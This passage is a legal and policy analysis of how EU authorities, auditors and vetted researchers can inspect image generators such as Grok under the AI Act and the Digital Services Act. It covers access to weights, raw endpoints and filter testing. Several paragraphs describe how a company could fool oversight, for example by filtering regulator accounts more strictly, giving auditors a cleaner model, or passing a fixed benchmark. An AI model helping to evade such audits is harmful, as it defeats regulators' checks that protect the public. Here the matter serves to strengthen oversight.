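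The AI Office can order a company to keep any data and documents needed to assess its compliance. An order early in an investigation could stop the company from deleting test results or user records, and perhaps also the weights from before an edit. Under the EU's general market surveillance rules, which now apply to the AI Office too, authorities can acquire products under a cover identity. For an image generator, this presumably means opening an ordinary account, which would let officials check that the company does not put stronger filters on accounts it knows belong to them.

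The regulation does not specify whether an order for access to a system can cover the model's weights. The AI Office could argue that it can, because the weights are part of the system and the order can demand explanations of how the system works. A company could reply that lawmakers wrote a separate procedure for models, with its own conditions, and that the AI Office should use it. The AI Office might then try Article 92, which allows it to assess a company's compliance with "obligations under this Regulation", a phrase broad enough to include the bans in Article 5. But Article 92 belongs to a section about the providers of general-purpose models, and the bans apply to systems. Until a court decides, a company asked for its weights in an investigation of sexual deepfakes would have a credible reason to object.

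National authorities have less direct access to the models. Under *Article 88*, only the Commission can enforce the obligations on general-purpose models, though a national authority can ask it to use its powers. If a French authority suspected that an app's safeguards were useless because of the underlying model, it could test the app but would have to ask the Commission to examine the model.

The fines for breaking the bans are much larger than those for refusing access to a model. They can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A start-up with a turnover of €20 million would therefore face a fine of at most €1.4 million.

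A company under investigation can also offer commitments, which the AI Office can make binding, so a promise to remove a capability could become legally enforceable. The AI Office can reopen the case if the company breaks its commitment or gave misleading information. The wording of the commitment would affect what access officials need to check it. They can use an ordinary account to test a promise that the product will not return intimate images of real people, but testing a promise that the model can no longer produce them would require at least a raw endpoint.

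### What the Act offers an artist

The Act does not require a company to stop its model from imitating an artist's style, or to prove that it has done so. The bans in Article 5 cover only sexual images, and copyright law generally does not protect a style as such. The Act offers artists only the copyright policy and training summary that Article 53 requires for general-purpose models.

The policy has to explain how the company complies with EU copyright law, particularly how it respects opt-outs. That law lets copyright owners exclude their works from commercial data mining, for example with a machine-readable notice on a website. An opt-out applies to future training and does not oblige the company to remove anything from a finished model.

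The summary is public, but it is too general to settle a dispute over one painter. Under the Commission's template, the company names the large public datasets it used and the web domains from which it collected the most material. A painter may learn that the company collected pictures from a gallery's website, but not which ones. Under the Act's recitals, the AI Office should also check whether a company has met these two duties without assessing the training data work by work. An evaluation under Article 92 is therefore very unlikely to show whether the model can still make pictures in the painter's style.

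An artist with a protected character is in a slightly better position. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models includes a promise to take proportionate technical measures against outputs that infringe copyright by reproducing training material. The AI Office could ask a company that signed this part of the code what measures it had taken, though here too a filter could be enough.

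### Who can set an inspection in motion

The Commission does not appear to have announced any evaluation under Article 92 by early December 2026. When the bans took effect, the only enforcement it reported was requests for information under the Digital Services Act to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. It asked them about nudification apps on their services, not about the models behind the apps. Regulation 2026/1755 does not oblige the Commission to announce an evaluation or publish the results, so an unannounced one could be under way. The power has existed only since August, and the AI Office has to request information before it can find the answers insufficient.

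Artists and independent researchers gain no access of their own. Anyone can complain about a system, and PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* describes an online tool for complaints about the systems that the AI Office supervises. The Commission says that people and organisations can also enforce the bans directly in court. A complaint with well-documented evidence from the public product might persuade officials to look further, but the complainant will not see the weights or join the inspection. The AI Office must tell a national authority within four months whether it will act on a request, but the omnibus regulation sets no such deadline for answering a member of the public.

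For the duties that apply to models, the Act gives the formal right to complain only to "downstream providers", the businesses that build products on someone else's model. A painter who suspects that a company's training documentation is false can write to the AI Office but cannot file this kind of formal complaint. A researcher who wants to examine the model has to become one of the Commission's experts and keep the company's secrets.

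## The Digital Services Act: audits of platforms that contain an image generator

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, gives independent researchers a right that the AI Act does not, to apply for a company's internal data and publish what they find. It also makes the largest platforms pay for an outside audit every year and lets the Commission demand documents, explanations and access. Lawmakers wrote these rules mainly for social networks and search engines, and none of the provisions discussed here mentions model weights. How far the rules apply to an image generator may depend partly on an investigation of Grok that the Commission opened in January 2026.

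### Which generators the Act covers

The audits and the researchers' access rights apply only to services that the European Commission has designated as very large online platforms or search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets the detailed audit rules, defines an "audited service" in the same way. The Commission designated X in April 2023, when it had 112 million monthly EU users, according to Nairametrics.

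A standalone generator such as Midjourney falls outside these rules unless the Commission designates it. To be designated, a service must have enough European users and be either a search engine or an online platform, meaning one that stores users' content and spreads it to the public. A service that only makes pictures privately for subscribers is neither. Midjourney also displays pictures publicly unless subscribers use its stealth mode, so the Commission would have a better argument for designating it if enough Europeans used it.

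A designation can cover some of a company's products and not others. X's designation covers the social network, where people use Grok through the @grok account or the Grok tab. It does not cover Grok.com or the stand-alone app, which are separate services, even though the restrictions of January 2026 were weakest there. If the same model serves all of them, an auditor could learn something about Grok.com and the app by testing the model through X, but not by testing only X's filters.

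### The words that decide what an outsider can reach

The table quotes the most important wording from the audit rules and from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022).

| Route | Who can use it | Deciding words | What it would most likely reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit (Article 37 and Regulation 2024/436) | An auditor whom the platform chooses and pays | "information technology systems, testing environments, personnel and premises" | Internal test results; a raw endpoint, if the platform has one |
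| Internal data (Article 40(4)) | Researchers whom a national regulator has vetted | "access to data" | Samples of prompts and images; perhaps test results |
| Public data (Article 40(12)) | Researchers, including those at non-profits | "publicly accessible in their online interface" | Pictures that users or @grok posted publicly |
| Information request (Article 67) | The Commission | "information relating to the suspected infringement" | Documents and test results |
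| Inspection (Article 69) | The Commission | "explanations on its organisation, functioning, IT system, algorithms" | Engineers' answers and demonstrations |
| Monitoring (Article 72) | The Commission | "access to, and explanations relating to, its databases and algorithms" | The model, and arguably its weights |

### What a yearly auditor can demand

Article 37, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, entitles auditors to "all relevant data and premises" and to answers to their questions. Under the detailed rules, before the audit starts, the platform must describe its internal controls and hand over "all present and historical measurements" connected with them. Suppose its engineers tried 10,000 hostile prompts and got sexual images from 40 per cent with the filters off and 0.3 per cent with them on. If the company uses those figures to monitor its compliance, the auditor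 should receive both. The 40 per cent figure would disprove any claim that the model itself could no longer make such images.

The phrase "testing environments" is an auditor's best argument for access to a raw endpoint. The recitals of the audit rules name generative models among the technologies auditors may encounter, and recommend sandbox tests and adversarial testing. A platform could object that the unfiltered model is irrelevant because users never reach it. The auditor could reply that nobody can judge how much a filter blocks without seeing what the model produces when the filter is off. The rules also define a "misstatement" to include errors and omissions in the testing environment that the platform supplies, so a company would be making a misstatement if it gave its auditor a cleaner model than the one its users get.

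It is much less certain whether auditors could search for embeddings or retrain a model. They would have to argue that the weights are part of the platform's IT systems and that the audit can't reach a conclusion without them. If another company owns the model, as xAI does with Grok, auditors would also have to show that the company is a relevant subcontractor or supplier, because the rules extend access to such companies.

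The platform chooses its auditor, but the auditor must not have provided it with related services. According to the recitals, these include one-off tests of the platform's content moderation, so a research group that a platform had hired to attack its filters could be ineligible to audit them. Academic publications count as evidence of expertise, and auditors can subcontract, so a specialist in concept erasure could join an audit without running it.

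The standard of proof is a "high but not absolute" level of confidence, and there is no minimum sample size. Auditors have to justify their sample sizes, take account of changes to the service, and sample the different groups of users who might get different results. Grok has two entry points inside X, serves free and paid accounts, and makes still images and video, which gives an auditor up to eight combinations to sample. X said it would block some images only where they were illegal, so each combination could behave differently in each of the 27 member states, which makes up to 216 cases. At 300 prompts each, the auditor would need up to 64,800 images, and would have to start again whenever X changed the model. If a platform released models as often as OpenAI did this autumn, eight weeks apart, a yearly audit would have to cover six or seven versions.

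A more basic weakness is that auditors are supposed to base their criteria on the platform's own benchmarks. If a platform's benchmark is a fixed list of 500 prompts and its filters block them all, the auditor could record a positive conclusion. The auditor can comment on a poor benchmark and choose other tests, but an auditor who does neither may learn little more than the platform already knew.

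### What the published audits should show

The yearly audit of X that covers January 2026 is especially relevant. Under the audit rules, a platform's first audit period starts four months after its designation, and each later period starts when the previous one ends. If X has kept to this cycle, the period that includes January 2026 ended around August. A platform must publish an audit report within three months of receiving it, so X's should appear around the end of 2026.

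These reports may show whether X's auditors have ever tested Grok's images, and whether auditors have tested the image tools in Microsoft's Bing and on Meta's platforms. Useful evidence of a test would include the number of prompts, the interface the auditor used, and whether the filters were on. A mention of generative AI alone does not show that anyone tested a generator. Platforms can remove confidential information from the public version, so a missing test result would not prove that there was no test.

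### What vetted researchers can ask for

To get internal data under Article 40(4), researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, and study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them. The regulator in the platform's home country (for X, Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán) vets them and sends the platform a reasoned request. The researchers must make their results public free of charge, whereas experts in an AI Act evaluation or an American lawsuit usually have to keep their findings confidential.

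The most useful data to request from X would be a random sample of image requests to Grok, including refused requests and those made in the private Grok tab. A sample from before and after the restrictions would show what share of requests Grok fulfilled, which the January counts could not, but it would still be evidence only about the product.

Researchers could plausibly request internal test results too. The Commission's delegated act on researcher access, which took effect in October 2025, lists data about pre-launch tests of new features among the examples of what they may request. It also provides for secure environments where they can work on sensitive data without taking it away.

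Weights would be much harder to get. A request for them would very probably fail, even though a file of weights is data in the ordinary sense and a secure environment could protect it. A separate paragraph of Article 40 requires platforms to explain "the design, the logic, the functioning and the testing" of their algorithms, but only regulators can use it. A platform could argue from this that lawmakers deliberately denied researchers access to algorithms. It could also ask the regulator to amend the request on the grounds that sharing the weights would expose trade secrets. The delegated act is too recent for the courts to have settled the question.

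Article 40(12) gives researchers, including those at non-profits, access to data that anyone can already see on the platform. They could use it to count @grok's public replies, but not to study pictures that people made privately in the Grok tab. The Commission has already enforced this provision against X. Its decision to fine X €120 million (European Commission, 2026), which a committee of the US House of Representatives has since published, has a section on X's failure to comply. X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and the US Justice Department said in September that it had applied to support X, according to Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. The judgment could affect how easily outsiders can collect evidence about any image generator that posts in public.

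### What the Commission can demand

The Commission usually starts by requesting information, which can include internal documents about an image generator. In May 2024 it ordered Microsoft to hand over internal documents about Bing's generative features, including its Image Creator. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* reports that X received a request about Grok on 19 September 2025, three months before the wave of undressing edits. The Commission can fine companies for incomplete or misleading answers, which gives them a reason to include inconvenient test results, but it has to know enough to ask for them.

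During an inspection, officials can question key staff and have the company explain its algorithms, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*. They can bring Commission-appointed auditors and experts. An official could find out which component blocks an image by asking an engineer to run the same prompt with the filters on and then off, although this demonstration would be weaker evidence than a test the official controls.

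Article 72 gives the Commission its strongest basis for seeking access to the model itself, because the Commission can use it to order "access" to algorithms as well as explanations of them. In January 2025 the Commission asked X for access to some of its commercial programming interfaces so that officials could study content moderation and how posts spread. An order for a raw endpoint to the model would go considerably further than that request, which covered access to a platform's content.

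X could dispute whether the word "algorithms" covers a model's weights. The Commission's AI Act rules name weights separately from source code, so X could argue that EU lawmakers would have named them in the DSA if they had meant to include them. The Commission has the better argument on substance, because an image model's code can't produce an image without its weights. But a company that wanted to delay could make a court decide. For a generator inside a large platform, the DSA gives the Commission broader grounds for acting than the AI Act does, but the AI Act is clearer about what the Commission can inspect.

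### The proceedings against X

The European Commission announced the Grok investigation on 26 January (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It also extended a 2023 investigation to cover X's plan to use Grok to choose which posts people see. The Commission's executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, said it was also looking at risks connected with Grok beyond the image feature that X had by then modified (Euronews, 2026).

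The case rests on three articles of the Act. Article 34 requires X to assess systemic risks every year and before it introduces any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks. Article 42 covers reporting, and the Commission is investigating whether X sent it a separate risk assessment for Grok before launching Grok's features on the platform.

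Jones (2026) reported in *EU opens probe into Musk's Grok chatbot* that a senior Commission official told reporters there were grounds to believe X had made no such assessment. According to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*, the Commission requested an assessment from X, but in its notice the Commission treats the assessment as something X should already have done.

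If the assessment does not exist, the Commission can prove a breach without generating any images, which would be quick and would avoid the legal problems of testing for illegal ones. But there would also be no record of what X had tested before launch. A proper assessment should have included such tests, and the Act requires platforms to keep the supporting documents for at least three years and give them to the Commission on request.

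### Whether Grok belonged in X's risk reports

X has published three annual risk reports under the Act. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), an essay that summarises a forthcoming study, says that none of the three mentioned Grok or assessed it as a risk. X had been building Grok into the platform since 2024.

Article 34 covers risks from a platform's "service and its related systems". Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and found that X offers Grok in three variants. She concludes that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. Her argument is convincing for the @grok account, which edited users' photographs and posted the results on X, but it would be weaker for Grok.com, which people can use without visiting X.

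The Commission seems to agree at least about the parts of Grok inside the platform, since its notice refers repeatedly to Grok's "functionalities" in X. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) goes further and describes both X and Grok as subject to the Act. A final decision would have to be more precise, because the scope of "related systems" determines which models the auditors should examine.

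X responded publicly to the investigation by referring to its statement of 14 January. The restrictions in that statement are relevant to whether X reduced the risk, but they do not explain why Grok was missing from the reports. Jones gives no explanation from X for the omission. X might argue that xAI's chatbot is a separate service, but this would be hard to defend because Grok replies to X users from an account on X.

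Vergnolle also found that X, in one of its reports, classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" and described the controls as managed. Auditors plan their tests partly around the platform's own risk analysis. If the auditor accepts a low rating and the report omits the image generator, the auditor has little reason to test the generator thoroughly. Under the rules, however, auditors should be sceptical and use outside information, and no auditor of X could plausibly have been unaware of Grok after January.

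### The case in December 2026

The investigation has been open for ten months, and Vergnolle wrote on 3 December as though it had no outcome yet. *Soziale Medien*, in the German newspaper inSüdthüringen, reported the same day that the Commission had issued 20 preliminary findings of a breach under the Act but had fined only Temu, AliExpress and X. X's fine dates from December 2025, before the Grok case began.

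A decision could be years away. The investigation that led to that fine took two years. On 3 December the Commission also issued preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements, in proceedings it had opened in April 2024. At the pace of the Meta case, X would receive preliminary findings about Grok in late summer 2028, and xAI would probably have replaced its image model several times by then.

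Analytics Insight's *EU orders X to preserve Grok AI records through 2026* reports that the Commission ordered X to keep Grok-related material, extending an earlier order about the platform's systems. If the Commission has not renewed the order, it expires at the end of this month. It is unclear whether the order covers old weights as well as documents. Without the weights that were live in January, nobody could rerun the prompts on that version with the filters off.

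Readers of press reports about X's compliance can easily confuse the two cases. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reported in July that the Commission had approved a plan from X. The plan presumably concerns the breaches behind the 2025 fine, including those over researchers' access to data, and its approval is not evidence that the Commission is satisfied with Grok.

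The Grok case could also end without a finding. The Commission closed another investigation of Facebook and Instagram on 30 November after Meta made concessions, according to inSüdthüringen. X could promise better filters and regular reports on how they perform. That might protect people well, but it would not show what the model can generate.

### Reducing a risk and removing a concept

The Meta findings illustrate what the Commission looks for in a risk case. According to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules*, the Commission said that Meta had not properly assessed how likely or severe the harm from scam advertisements was, and that its measures were inadequate. Part of the evidence was that the risk had hardly changed across Meta's first four annual reports. A fine can reach 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

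For an image generator, this approach tests whether the platform reduced the harm, by whatever means. As with the AI Act's ban, good filters could be enough even if no concept has been removed from the model. A platform could also erase nudity from its model completely and still fail the audit because users upload pictures made elsewhere and the platform is slow to take them down.

An audit would rarely address an artist's style, because the Act's systemic risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, and imitating a style is generally lawful. An audit is more likely to address a protected character, since pictures that infringe copyright are illegal content, but the auditor would still ask how widely those pictures spread on the platform.

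An audit could test a removal claim if the platform relied on the claim in its risk report. If X wrote that it had reduced the risk by erasing a concept from Grok's weights, the auditor would have to judge whether the erasure worked, and testing the product with its filters on would not be enough. The auditor would have a strong case for access to a raw endpoint, and a reasonable one for access to search the weights. A platform can avoid these tests by listing only its filters in the report, which may also be a more honest description of how it reduces the risk.
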